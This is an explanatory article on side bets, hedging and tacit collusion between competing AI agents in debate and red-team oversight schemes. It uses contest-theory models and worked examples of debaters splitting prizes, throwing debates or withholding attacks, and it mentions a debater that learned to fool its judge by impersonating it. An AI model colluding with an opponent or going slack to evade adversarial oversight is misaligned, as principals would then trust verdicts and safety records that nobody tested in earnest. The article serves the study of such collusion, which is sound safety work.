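# Side bets, hedging and hidden cooperation between competing AI agents

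## What are side bets between competing AI agents, and why do they matter?

A side bet between competing AI agents is a private agreement to pay each other depending on who wins their contest. Such bets matter for AI safety because several methods for checking AI systems set one system against another and rely on rewarding each for exposing the other's mistakes. An agent that also receives a payment when it loses has less reason to expose those mistakes, even if the agents still appear to be competing.

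Few experiments have directly studied bets between AI debaters. Most of the evidence comes from the economics of contracts, contests between people, and experiments in which language models accept payments or fix prices together. Some of this evidence concerns payments and much of it concerns collusion in general, so it applies to bets only by analogy.

### Why a principal sets two systems against each other

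Economists call someone who delegates a task the principal, and whoever carries it out the agent. Here the agent is an AI system that chooses actions to pursue a goal or reward. The principal is the person or organisation that sets up the contest, gives out the rewards and wants the result.

The principal's problem is that the agent knows more than the principal does. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies two old ideas from economics, hidden information and hidden action, to AI systems. Information is hidden when, for example, the seller of a used car knows its faults and the buyer does not. Action is hidden when, for example, an employer cannot see how hard an employee works. The standard remedy for hidden action is to pay by results. In the paper's example, a mine owner who pays a flat wage gets a lazy miner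 and an expected profit of $1,000. A $100 bonus for a good find gives the miner enough reason to work hard and raises the expected profit to about $1,433.

Rewarding an agent for its results only works if the principal can recognise a good result, which is difficult with advanced AI. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) distinguishes three levels of difficulty. For simple tasks, a person can show the system what to do. For harder tasks, such as a robot doing a backflip, a person may be unable to demonstrate the task but can still tell whether the system has succeeded. At the third level, the system's answers may have flaws too subtle for a person to notice. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues) describes a proposal to have a second, equally capable system point out these flaws. The principal then no longer has to grade an answer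 from scratch and can reward each agent according to how it does against the other, which economists call relative performance evaluation.

### Debate

Irving and colleagues, then at OpenAI, turned this idea into a game with five rules.

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each states an answer, and the answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent wins.
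5. The game is zero-sum, and each agent maximises its own probability of winning.

In one illustration, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may have known nothing about passports at the start, and only has to settle the last point in dispute.

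The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, the hope is that both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at a Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only its own).

Some mathematics supports this hope. If a fast algorithm *H* (one that runs in polynomial time) replaces the human judge, and Alice alone answers question *q*, she needs to find a statement *x* that *H* accepts: ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*). That covers the class of problems known as NP, whose solutions are easy to check. If Bob can reply, Alice needs a statement that *H* accepts whatever reply *y* he makes: ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*). With polynomially many rounds, optimal play settles any question in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and that computer scientists believe to be much larger. The judge never checks every possible reply,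 so the result depends on Bob looking for one that refutes Alice's statement. If he has a reason not to look, her statement has been tested only against the replies he chose to make.

An early experiment gave the idea some support. Irving and colleagues had a judge program classify handwritten digits from a few pixels. With six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. But the debaters were search procedures built only to win, so the experiment could not test whether a debater would stop trying to win if it could gain more by doing something else.

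Irving and colleagues (2018) consider what happens when debating agents stop opposing each other. They warn that if both agents are rewarded when both seem honest, they could collude on statements that sound consistent but are both lies. A strong enough agent might also hack the debate software so that both sides win forever. In both cases the official reward stops being zero-sum, whereas a side bet can leave the official reward unchanged.

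Later theory made the dependence on the reward explicit. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a debate protocol counts as successful if every equilibrium of its zero-sum game leads the first agent to answer almost all questions correctly. If the agents privately change the payoffs, they are playing a different game, which the theorem does not cover.

Debate is now a working training method. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Google model to play both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. A weaker model judges them by voting eight times. Alice's reward is the fraction of votes she wins, *r*, and Bob's is 1 − *r*, so if Alice wins six votes, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. When Alice trained alone, she learned to fool the judge, often with text that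 impersonated it, and her accuracy declined. With Bob present, accuracy peaked about two percentage points higher and held up through much more training.

In that study, some prompts told Bob to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, but his reward rose only when Alice lost votes. He ended up attacking and nitpicking just as he did under a prompt that told him to attack. So if a side deal changed Bob's actual reward, his behavior might well change to match, whatever his prompt told him. This is an inference, since the agents in the experiment could not bet, and it fits best where the deal changes the reward during training. A bet between two models that have already been trained would have to affect their behavior through their reasoning instead.

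### Red-team games

A red-team game rewards one system for finding faults in another. The best-documented recent example is Self-RedTeam. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes it in almost the same terms as debate. An attacker writes a prompt, a defender answers it, and a reward model acts as the judge, scoring the prompt and answer together between −1 and 1. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker tries to lower it.

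Liu and colleagues prove that if the attacker and defender reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to any prompt scores at least zero, which counts as safe under the reward model. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores exactly zero. Roughly, if the defender's answer to some prompt scored below zero, the attacker would switch to that prompt, and the defender would then do better by refusing. In tests, training both sides together produced attacks that were 17.8% more diverse than those from an attacker facing a fixed defender, and cut successful attacks on some already safety-trained models by up to 95%.

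The guarantee holds only if the attacker is trying to lower the defender's score. An attacker with a stake in the defender's success would benefit from withholding its best prompts. The defender's record would then look excellent, and the principal might release a model whose worst faults nobody had tried to find.

### Ten points to the winner

Suppose Alice and Bob debate a question, and the principal gives 10 points to the winner and 0 to the loser. The prize spread, the difference between what an agent receives for winning and for losing, is 10 points. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain always equals the other side's loss. These payoffs add up to 10, but subtracting 5 from each gives +5 and −5, which add up to zero. This subtraction does not change the equilibria, as Kenton and colleagues note of their own rewards.

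A side payment, such as Bob handing Alice 2 points, is any transfer between contestants that is not part of the principal's rules. A side contract is an agreement between contestants that fixes side payments or actions. It is a side bet if the payments depend on the contest's outcome.

If the two debaters agree that the winner will give the loser 3 points, they have made a side bet. It is also a hedge for each of them, meaning a bet that gives an agent points when it loses and so narrows the gap between winning and losing. The winner now ends up with 7 points and the loser with 3, a spread of 4, while the principal still records 10 and 0. A bet can also widen the gap. If the loser had to give the winner 3 points, the spread would grow to 16 and the debaters would have more reason to compete.

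The bet moves points between Alice and Bob without creating any, so both can gain only if something besides the points differs between them or matters to them. For example, they may have different forecasts, dislike risk or want to save effort. The bet also requires a way to transfer points, or something else the agents value, from one to the other.

Collusion, the wider term, is cooperation between agents that the principal does not want and that harms the principal or third parties. The definition specifies unwanted cooperation because AI systems are often made to cooperate deliberately. *The Alignment Waltz* (2025) describes a safety method in which one agent answers users, another gives it feedback, and both pursue the same goal of answers that are safe without needless refusals. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) proves that making debaters opponents can be worse for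 learning than letting them cooperate. A principal may reasonably choose either arrangement. The problem arises when the principal has chosen opposition and relies on it, but the agents cooperate instead.

### Payments, bets and collusion without a deal

If Alice never mentions the passport in the holiday debate, at least three kinds of arrangement could explain her silence. They are easy to confuse because each would produce the same transcript.

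Bob may have rewarded Alice for leaving out the passport. A contract that gives her 3 points for doing so rewards a specific action, so Bob has to be able to check that she did it. In a debate, he can check by reading her statements.

Alice may instead bet on Bob. The contract then covers only the verdict, so she remains free to raise the passport. But she has less to gain from winning, and may be less willing to argue at length about visas and postal times. The bet can be settled from the result alone, which the principal announces.

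Agents may also cooperate without any agreement. Over a long series of debates, each agent might find that when it lets a weak point pass, the other does the same. Economists call this tacit collusion, and the standard examples come from pricing software. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that after German petrol stations began adopting pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations, which strongly suggests that the algorithms had learned not to undercut each other. Language models can behave similarly. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites an experiment in which two model-run firms sold two goods and could not communicate. Each firm withdrew from the good that the other could make more cheaply, so they divided the market.

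The distinction matters when reading the evidence, because none of the studies cited here tests a debater that has bet money on its opponent. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports that language-model agents needed a reward to start colluding and then often carried on after the reward stopped, which is a finding about payment for conduct. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) concerns tacit price-setting. The studies that *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) reviews come a little closer, since they show that language models' behaviour responds to the contracts they are under. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), competing agents accept secret alliances that they themselves describe as unfair.

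### What is hidden

Debaters can have a side bet without exchanging secret messages during the debate. The principal can read every statement, confirm that the judge followed the instructions, see 10 points go to one side and 0 to the other, and find nothing wrong. But the principal can't see what each debater stood to gain when it chose what to say.

The debate itself also reveals little. A debater that deliberately ignores a flaw looks the same as one that failed to find it, so this is a case of hidden action in Rauba and colleagues' sense. A correct verdict does not prove good faith either. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that such a verdict does not show what else a debater was pursuing.

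### Where side bets fit among multi-agent risks

In a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond and colleagues sort failures among groups of AI agents by whether cooperation is desirable. When it is desirable but breaks down, they call the failure miscoordination if the agents share a goal and conflict if their goals partly differ. When agents cooperate even though it is undesirable, they call it collusion. Side bets in a debate or red-team game are a form of collusion.

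Side bets fit slightly awkwardly into the scheme of Hammond and colleagues, which leaves one box empty, the one for fully opposed agents whose cooperation would be desirable. In such a game neither agent can gain without an equal loss to the other, so they have nothing to cooperate over. The same logic would rule out collusion between debaters with a zero-sum reward if both cared only about the official points and agreed on the odds. Side bets become possible when the agents also care about other things or disagree about the odds, because a trade can then appeal to both. In the extreme case, two debaters who pool their winnings may be better described as a single agent facing the judge. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes that a group counts as one agent when treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal successfully predicts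 what it does.

Hammond and colleagues also distinguish explicit collusion, which involves communication, from tacit collusion, which doesn't. A side bet seems explicit, since one agent has to propose terms and another has to accept them. But Hammond and colleagues warn that the distinction may be less clear for AI agents, whose communication can be very different from ours and whose choices may match simply because they share a common origin. Kenton and colleagues, for example, had two copies of one model debate each other, and such copies might conceivably reach the same understanding without communicating.

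Safety methods that rely on AI systems having different objectives fail at once if the systems collude, according to Hammond and colleagues' report. Some researchers expect collusion to be easy to prevent by restricting the agents' communication channels, training data or objectives, but Hammond and colleagues found very few studies that had tested this. On its *Collusion* page, the Cooperative AI Foundation still asks for basic work, including ways to detect and prevent collusion and benchmarks of how readily AI agents collude. Research on debate has mostly assumed that debaters won't collude, sometimes openly. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which measures how well weaker judges cope with stronger debaters, assumes that both debaters will argue in earnest and lists this as a limitation, because advanced agents might work together to deceive the judge.

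## How does a bet on the opponent weaken the incentive to win?

A bet on the opponent narrows the prize spread, which weakens the incentive to work at winning. Economists have had a simple way to calculate this effect since the late 1970s.

Lazear and Rosen (1979), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, asked why a firm might pay workers by rank, as a tennis tournament does, instead of by output. In their model, two workers' output depends partly on how much they invest in skill and partly on luck, and whoever produces more wins the larger prize. The gap between the two prizes determines how much each worker invests, so raising both prizes equally makes people keener to enter but doesn't make them try harder. For workers who don't mind risk, the right gap gives the same incentives as paying for each unit produced, and the firm only has to see who did better. A side bet between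 the contestants breaks Lazear and Rosen's assumption that they "do not communicate or collude".

### A debate with costly effort

The example that follows is a constructed illustration based on Lazear and Rosen's approach. Its numbers do not come from real debaters.

Suppose that Alice and Bob are equally able debaters, and that each chooses an effort between 0 and 1. Call Alice's effort *e*₁ and Bob's *e*₂. Alice's probability of winning is

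1/2 + (*e*₁ − *e*₂)/2.

Effort *e* costs a debater *c*·*e*²/2 points, so each extra bit of effort costs more than the last. The winner receives *D* points and the loser receives none, which makes the prize spread *D*. Alice's expected payoff is therefore

*D*·[1/2 + (*e*₁ − *e*₂)/2] − *c*·*e*₁²/2.

A little more effort raises Alice's expected prize at the rate *D*/2 and her costs at the rate *c*·*e*₁. She does best where the two rates are equal, at *e*₁ = *D*/(2*c*). This does not depend on Bob's effort, so she would choose the same effort whatever he did. Bob's choice works the same way.

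If *D* = 10 and *c* = 10, each debater chooses an effort of 0.5. Each wins half the time, so each expects 5 points in prizes. Subtracting 1.25 points for effort leaves 3.75.

Both would be better off if neither tried, since each would still win half the time and would net 5. But without enforcement, each would have an incentive to break a promise not to try. If Bob made no effort, Alice could go back to an effort of 0.5, win three-quarters of the time and net 6.25, while Bob would net 2.5.

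### Adding the side bet

Suppose each debater promises to give the other *s* points if it wins. The winner gets *D* − *s* and the loser gets *s*, so the spread is *D* − 2*s*. The bet is subtracted twice because a debater who wins gives up *s* and also misses the *s* it would have received for losing. The same calculation as before gives an effort of (*D* − 2*s*)/(2*c*).

| Bet | Winner ends with | Loser ends with | Spread | Effort | Cost of effort | Each nets, on average |
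|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| Winner pays loser 2 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 4.55 |
| Winner pays loser 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Loser pays winner 2 | 12 | −2 | 14 | 0.7 | 2.45 | 2.55 |

The bet works where the promise alone failed because it changes each debater's incentives. When *s* = 5, Alice gets 5 points whether she wins or loses, so secretly working harder would take more effort without earning her any more points.

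The debaters gain exactly the points they save by making less effort. Each still expects 5 points before effort is deducted, and saves 0.80 points of effort when *s* = 2 and the full 1.25 when *s* = 5. The principal still awards 10 points in total, but gets 40% less effort when *s* = 2 and none when *s* = 5. Each debater still wins half the time, so the record of wins and losses looks the same as before.

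In general, each debater gains *s*(*D* − *s*)/(2*c*), which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The 3-point bet from the holiday debate would give each of them 1.05 of the 1.25 points available. They therefore have little reason to hedge completely, and with a partial hedge they still argue a little. If *s* went above 5, each debater would get more points by losing than by winning, so they would compete to lose.

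A bet on the opponent is in effect a consolation prize that the contestants add without telling the principal. *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (2025) proves that, in the contests it models, removing a prize for last place raises every contestant's effort, and equal prizes lead to no effort.

Contestants do not always want equal prizes. *Tournaments with prize-setting agents* studies contests in which the contestants openly set the spread themselves, as when union members bargain over how to distribute wages. Its contestants differ, and large spreads go with low uncertainty about how effort turns into performance. Alice and Bob are evenly matched, so equal prizes only save them effort. A debater who expected to win most of the time might want to keep the prize for winning or demand something extra for giving it up.

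### Betting on oneself

A bet on oneself strengthens the incentive to win. If the loser pays the winner 2 points, each debater's effort rises to 0.7. The principal gets more effort at no extra cost, but each debater's net payoff falls to 2.55. Debaters who agreed on the odds and were indifferent to risk would turn this bet down, although overconfident ones might accept it.

Lazear and Rosen show that a tournament already contains a bet, in which each worker bets on winning. The prizes in their model are equivalent to an ordinary payment for each worker's expected output plus a fair gamble, where both workers pay an entrance fee and the winner takes both fees. In the debate, prizes of 10 and 0 are equivalent to giving each debater 5 points and having each stake them on itself. The side bet with *s* = 5 exactly cancels that stake, so it removes the whole incentive to win.

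### Betting with outsiders

Alice can bet on Bob without his agreement. Suppose outsiders trade contracts that each pay 1 point if Bob wins, and Alice holds *N* of them. She receives *D* if she wins and *N* if she loses, so her spread is *D* − *N*. What she paid for the contracts doesn't affect her effort, because she has spent it whether she wins or loses. With *D* = 10, holding 4 contracts cuts her effort from 0.5 to 0.3, and if she holds more than 10, she prefers to lose.

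Whether this is profitable depends on the price. If traders think the debate is even, a contract costs about half a point. Suppose Alice buys 4 contracts at that price and Bob, unaware of the bet, keeps his effort at 0.5. Alice wins 40% of the time and nets 3.95 on average, slightly more than the 3.75 she would get without betting. If she buys 20 contracts for 10 points and then concedes the debate, she collects 20 and nets 10.

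A side bet with Bob could never bring both debaters more than 1.25 points each, because saved effort was all they had to share. The outside bet also takes money from the traders who sold the contracts, so Alice's profit is limited only by how many contracts she can buy before the price rises. When evenly matched debaters hedge with each other, the principal gets a verdict based on less evidence, but when Alice throws the debate, the verdict favours Bob's answer even if it is wrong.

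Economists have studied this problem in prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models employees who bet on whether their company will finish a project on time and can also help or hinder it at some cost to themselves. Employees work for the project if and only if they have bet on its success, and those who bet against it work to delay it. These efforts partly cancel out, so some of the work is wasted, but one side usually has more effect. With two equally cautious employees, the net effect favours whichever outcome the market price implies is less likely.

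Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) raise the same concern about sabotage when a company runs a market on its own product release, and they work out which payment rules do not reward sabotage.

Research on traders with outside incentives usually looks at the reverse case, in which someone distorts the price because of a stake elsewhere. In *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, Chen, Gao and colleagues give the example of a vaccine maker that might push up a market's flu forecast so that the government orders more vaccine. They also consider a trader who prefers one outcome to another, and point out that if this trader is indifferent to risk, the preference doesn't affect what the trader earns in the market. That holds because the trader can't influence the event. Since Alice can influence the event she bets on, her bet and her prize can't be treated separately.

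Two contestants who can both trade may cooperate without a side contract. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) models two people who each cast a yes or no vote and can first bet, one after the other, on the average vote. If the second person is likely enough to trade, the first moves the price part of the way towards one result and leaves the rest of the profit for the second. Both then vote for that result, whatever they privately believe. Under one standard payment rule, the first moves the price from 0.50 to 0.75 and the second moves it to 1. The first earns 0.1875 and the second 0.0625, both paid by whoever runs the market. In one example, they cooperate in this way unless the second person is more than 95% likely not to trade.

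*Trading On A Rigged Game*, by Chakraborty and Das, describes similar incentives on Augur, a real betting platform where the people whose votes settle a market can also bet in it. Two debaters who could trade on their own debate might likewise converge on a winner and share the profits, though no experiment has tested this with AI debaters.

The best evidence that people change outcomes to win bets comes from bets on the price of Bitcoin. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studies a contract on the betting site Polymarket that pays $1 if Bitcoin rises over a five-minute window. A holder can buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds to push the price above its starting level. After the contract launched in February 2026, net order flow on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the final ten seconds of each window, and part of the resulting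 price change then reversed. A side with at least a 90% chance of winning just before the close normally lost 1% of the time, but it lost 34% of the time when a large late push went against it.

Dai and colleagues attribute $8.2 million of profit over two months to 821 accounts. They identified these accounts by their profits and could not observe anyone's intentions, but a later rule change supports their explanation. In August 2026, Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price over 60 seconds, so a ten-second push had a sixth of its former effect. A similarly chosen group of accounts made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change and $8,000 in the 79 days after it. These traders were trying to bring about a result, whereas Alice would be trying to lose, but in both cases changing the outcome is worthwhile when the contracts pay more than the change costs.

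### Other reasons to win

The model assumes that Alice cares only about points and effort, but people often care about other things too. In *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict*, Kimbrough and Sheremeta ran a laboratory experiment in which one person could offer another a binding payment to avoid a costly conflict. Theory predicted that recipients would accept these offers, but 30% of recipients rejected them. Pride is only one possible explanation. The experiment studied people, but an AI agent might have something comparable to pride if training had given it a strong habit of arguing well regardless of the reward.

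Winning may also bring benefits that the bet doesn't cover. Lazear and Rosen suggest that a company president's high salary motivates the vice-presidents who hope to win the job, so the prize for doing well today includes the chance to compete for a larger one later. Suppose a good record makes the principal more likely to keep using Alice, and she values this at 4 points per win. If she and Bob split today's 10 points equally, her spread is still 4 and her effort is 0.2. Her incentive would disappear completely only if the winner paid the loser 7 of the 10 points.

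### What effort means for an AI agent

The agents' gain in the model comes entirely from avoiding effort, so it matters whether an AI agent has any reason to avoid it. For a debater, effort could mean searching for flaws in the other side's answer, or using computation to check whether a suspected flaw is real. It could also mean taking a risk, since Bob can use the mistake against Alice if she raises the passport problem and turns out to be wrong. If the two are copies of one model, exposing Bob's misleading argument might also teach the judge to recognise the same argument when Alice uses it.

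Somebody pays for computation, but it may not be the agent. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) argues that in economic settings it is reasonable to treat an AI agent as maximising its payment minus the cost of the task, though it acknowledges that this partly conflates the agent with the company that provides it. As an example, it cites changes that made Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, more frugal in how much thinking it devotes to each task. An agent would have a cost of effort in the model's sense if it were trained with a penalty for long reasoning, but it might have none if its reward ignored the length of its reasoning.

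Where computation does cost the agent something, effort may not decline as smoothly as it does for Alice and Bob. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) measures effort in reasoning tokens, the small pieces of text that a model generates while working through a problem. With *x* tokens, the model's accuracy is *M*(1 − e^(−*kx*)), where *M* is its maximum accuracy and *k* sets how quickly accuracy approaches that maximum. The agent receives a share α of the value of the task. If α is at or below a threshold τ, the agent's best choice is to use no tokens. Above the threshold, if every token costs the same, the best accuracy for the agent to aim for is *M*(1 − τ/α).

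An agent whose share is ten times the threshold therefore reaches 90% of its maximum accuracy, and halving its share reduces this to 80%. If the share is only twice the threshold, the agent reaches 50%, and halving its share stops it from reasoning. This models payment for one agent's results, with no opponent and no bet. If debaters faced similar costs, a side bet that hedged part of the prize might make little difference to a debater with a large prize at stake, but could stop one with a small prize from trying.

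There is some evidence that promised rewards don't affect language models' effort the way the theory assumes. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight short tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers or counting the zeros in a grid. Offering the models money for correct answers had no detectable effect on their accuracy. The effort also cost little, averaging less than 25 cents for 20 attempts at a task by the two most accurate models.

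However, the models in that experiment never received the money and lost nothing by reasoning more. The finding suggests just telling a debater about a side bet might not change how hard it argues. It is weak evidence of how a debater would behave if it were trained on rewards that the side bet altered.

A side bet between debaters has much less effect if the penalty for effort is small. Suppose *c* is 1 instead of 10. Alice and Bob then make the maximum effort of 1 without a bet, and also if the winner pays the loser 4 points, because the remaining spread of 2 is enough to justify it. The bet saves them no effort, so they have no reason to make it. If effort carries no penalty at all, only an exact hedge removes the incentive to win. Even then, the debaters are indifferent between winning and losing, so their training might still lead them to argue properly. The outside bet doesn't depend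 on saving effort. If Alice holds more than 10 contracts on Bob, she prefers to lose even when effort carries no penalty.

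## When can opponents with opposed rewards both gain from a side deal?

If two debaters care only about their points, agree on the odds and don't mind risk, no side deal can make both better off. This is debate's main theoretical protection against side bets. It fails if the debaters can save effort, as Alice and Bob did above. It also fails if they dislike risk, disagree about the odds, face a judge who can reward or penalise both, have goals outside the contest, or can gain from a third player.

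The proof is short. Suppose Alice and Bob always share 10 points, so that if Alice receives *a*, Bob receives 10 − *a*. They sign a contract under which Alice pays Bob *t* points. The payment can depend on anything that happens, it can be negative, and the contract can change how they argue. Writing E for an average over the possible outcomes, the two now expect

Alice: E[*a*] − E[*t*]

Bob: 10 − E[*a*] + E[*t*].

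These add up to 10, as did their expectations before the contract. Any gain for one is therefore a loss for the other, so one of them should refuse.

The proof depends on all its assumptions. Alice's and Bob's averages cancel only if both use the same probabilities. An average measures what a gamble is worth to a debater only if the debater is indifferent to risk. The total stays at 10 only if the debaters care about nothing but points and nobody else contributes to the deal or loses from it.

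The protection is also weaker than it sounds, because debaters with no reason to sign a deal don't always have a reason to refuse it. Two evenly matched debaters who agree to split the prize each expect 5 points, the same as without the deal, so even a small additional benefit would be enough to make them sign.

### Risk aversion

A risk-averse agent prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. Suppose the prize is 100 points and each debater values *w* points at √*w*. An even chance of 100 or 0 is worth half of √100, which is 5. A sure 50 points is worth √50, or about 7.07. Both debaters therefore gain if they agree to split the prize evenly, whoever wins.

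The debaters can get most of the benefit without an equal split. If the winner gives the loser only 10 points, the contest is worth 6.32 to each debater, which is nearly two-thirds of the possible improvement.

Debaters with unequal chances of winning can also gain from a deal. If Alice has an 80% chance of winning, the contest is worth 8 to her, the same as a guaranteed 64 points. Bob's 20% chance is worth 2, the same as a guaranteed 4 points. Together they need only 68 points to be as satisfied as they would be with the contest, which leaves 32 to share.

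Both opponents can gain from a deal even if only one of them is risk-averse. Suppose Alice and Bob are equally likely to win a debate worth 100 points, and only Alice minds risk. She would accept a guaranteed 40 points, leaving Bob with 60 instead of the 50 he expected on average. Because the prize is fixed, guaranteeing Alice's share also guarantees Bob's, so he loses his incentive to win even though he never wanted insurance.

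A principal could easily miss this problem because, without a deal, one debater ends up with a value of 10 and the other with 0, so the contest is zero-sum in value as well as in points. The deal adds an outcome that the official rules don't offer, 50 points each, which raises the debaters' combined value from 10 to more than 14.

*Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser, 2024) proves that, after rescaling, a two-player game is zero-sum exactly when the players rank all outcomes, and all gambles between them, in opposite orders. Opposite rankings of the definite outcomes are not enough. For example, Alice and Bob rank a win for Alice, an equal split and a win for Bob in opposite orders, but both prefer the split to tossing a coin to decide who wins.

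Evidence on whether AI agents dislike risk comes from hypothetical gambles, not from bets between opponents. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens and GPT-5.1 valued it at 9.29. GPT-5.6 reached 9.49, the score of an agent that doesn't mind risk on this test. Claude Opus 5 was an exception among the newer models, scoring about 9.1 when it chose for itself. Two agents with that score would each gain only about 0.4 tokens from a hedge on an expected prize of 10.

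Larger stakes might make a hedge more attractive. Mikaelson and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% of a gamble's average value for certainty when the average was $10, and about 15% when it was $10 million. Models also tended to be more cautious when told that their tokens would determine something concrete, such as extra computing power.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) estimated that every model it tested was risk-averse. But choices between lotteries may be a poor guide to other behaviour. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) tested 54 models and found that a model's lottery choices did not predict how risky its advice was on people's real dilemmas. Risk aversion also depends on training. A debater that has learned to maximise its average reward, which is the aim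 of standard reinforcement learning, is indifferent to risk in that reward, so it gains nothing from the lower risk a hedge offers.

### Disagreement about the odds

Suppose Alice thinks she has a 0.7 chance of winning, while Bob puts her chance at 0.4. Bob sells her a contract for 0.55 points that pays 1 point if she wins. Alice expects to receive 0.7 for her 0.55, a gain of 0.15. Bob expects to pay out 0.4, so he also expects to gain 0.15.

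Alice and Bob have each bet on themselves, so this is not a hedge. Alice now gets 10.45 points if she wins and −0.55 if she loses, which widens her prize spread from 10 to 11. Bob's spread widens by the same amount. The principal may have little reason to object when overconfident debaters bet like this.

Pessimism has the opposite effect. Suppose each debater expects the other to win, so that Alice puts her chance of winning at 0.4 and Bob puts it at 0.7. Alice sells Bob the contract for 0.55, and both again expect to gain 0.15 per contract. If she sells him ten, she ends up with 5.5 points and he ends up with 4.5 whoever wins, so neither has any reason left to win. Both prefer this to no deal, under which she expected 4 points and he expected 3.

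A disagreement like this may disappear during the negotiation. If Bob is eager to bet on Alice, she may conclude that he knows of a weakness in his own case, and raise her estimate of her chances. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, avoids this problem by assuming that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree.

Critch studies two parties, such as rival countries, that jointly build a machine to act for both. If nobody can improve their agreement for one party without harming the other, the machine must gradually give more weight to the party whose beliefs better predict what it observes. Suppose the parties start with equal weight, and the machine observes something to which one gave a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2. Their weights become four to one. In effect, each party has bet its influence over the machine on its own beliefs. *Servant of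 Many Masters* (2017) concludes that contracts between parties with different beliefs will tend to settle bets implicitly. Two agents could therefore agree on a joint plan that contains a bet without describing it as one.

In a 2020 online discussion among debate researchers, one participant pointed out that two AI systems with completely opposed goals can still cooperate if they assign different probabilities to events. Another agreed, giving the example of a person who thinks an object is chocolate and an enemy who thinks it is poison. Both will be happy for the first person to eat it. But the second participant had assumed that the debaters would be copies of one model, which would remove most such disagreements. The remaining cases would require the copies' beliefs to diverge during the debate, and the participant could not see how that would happen.

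The debate itself could cause copies to disagree about who will win. Copies that defend opposite answers look for different evidence, and each might overrate its own side. They would then bet on themselves, which would give each more reason to win. Copies that mainly noticed the weaknesses in their own arguments would be more worrying, because they would want to hedge. No experiment has tested which of these happens.

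### A judge who can reward or penalise both

Principals sometimes have good reasons to give up zero-sum rewards. For example, it seems natural to reward both debaters when both give good answers, or to penalise both when they leave the judge confused. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, share Irving and colleagues' worry that rewarding both debaters encourages collusion, and extend that worry to penalising both. They describe the resulting attitude as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me".

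In their model, a small change to the scoring can produce this. Two debaters each answer a question with a number and then reveal facts to a judge, who forms a final estimate. Each debater loses points for its own answer's distance from that estimate and gains points for its opponent's distance from it. Any change in the estimate therefore either helps one debater and hurts the other or affects neither score.

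If the principal dropped the points for the opponent's distance, both debaters could get a perfect score by giving the same answer and revealing only facts that lead the judge to it, even if the answer is wrong. Under the original scoring, identical answers always earn both debaters zero, so they gain nothing by steering the judge toward a shared answer.

In another example from the 2020 discussion, a debater finds a fatal flaw in the opponent's proposal that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater should point out the flaw if a confused judge declares a draw, but keep quiet if both debaters lose when the judge is confused.

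Suppose the debate is even, with the usual 10 points at stake. If Alice points out the flaw, there is a 10% chance that the judge is confused; otherwise, she has a 55% chance of winning. If confusion leads to a draw that gives each debater 5 points, she expects 0.9 × 5.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5.45 points from speaking and 5 from silence, so she speaks. If both get nothing when the judge is confused, she expects only 4.95 points from speaking, so she stays silent even if Bob offers her nothing.

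A milder penalty would not keep Alice silent by itself. Suppose each debater receives 4 points after an inconclusive debate, 1 point less than in a draw. Alice then expects 5.35 points from speaking and 5 from staying silent, so she still has a reason to speak. But when she speaks, Bob's expected score falls from 5 to 4.45. If he gave her 0.45 points to stay silent, both would be 0.10 points better off than if she spoke.

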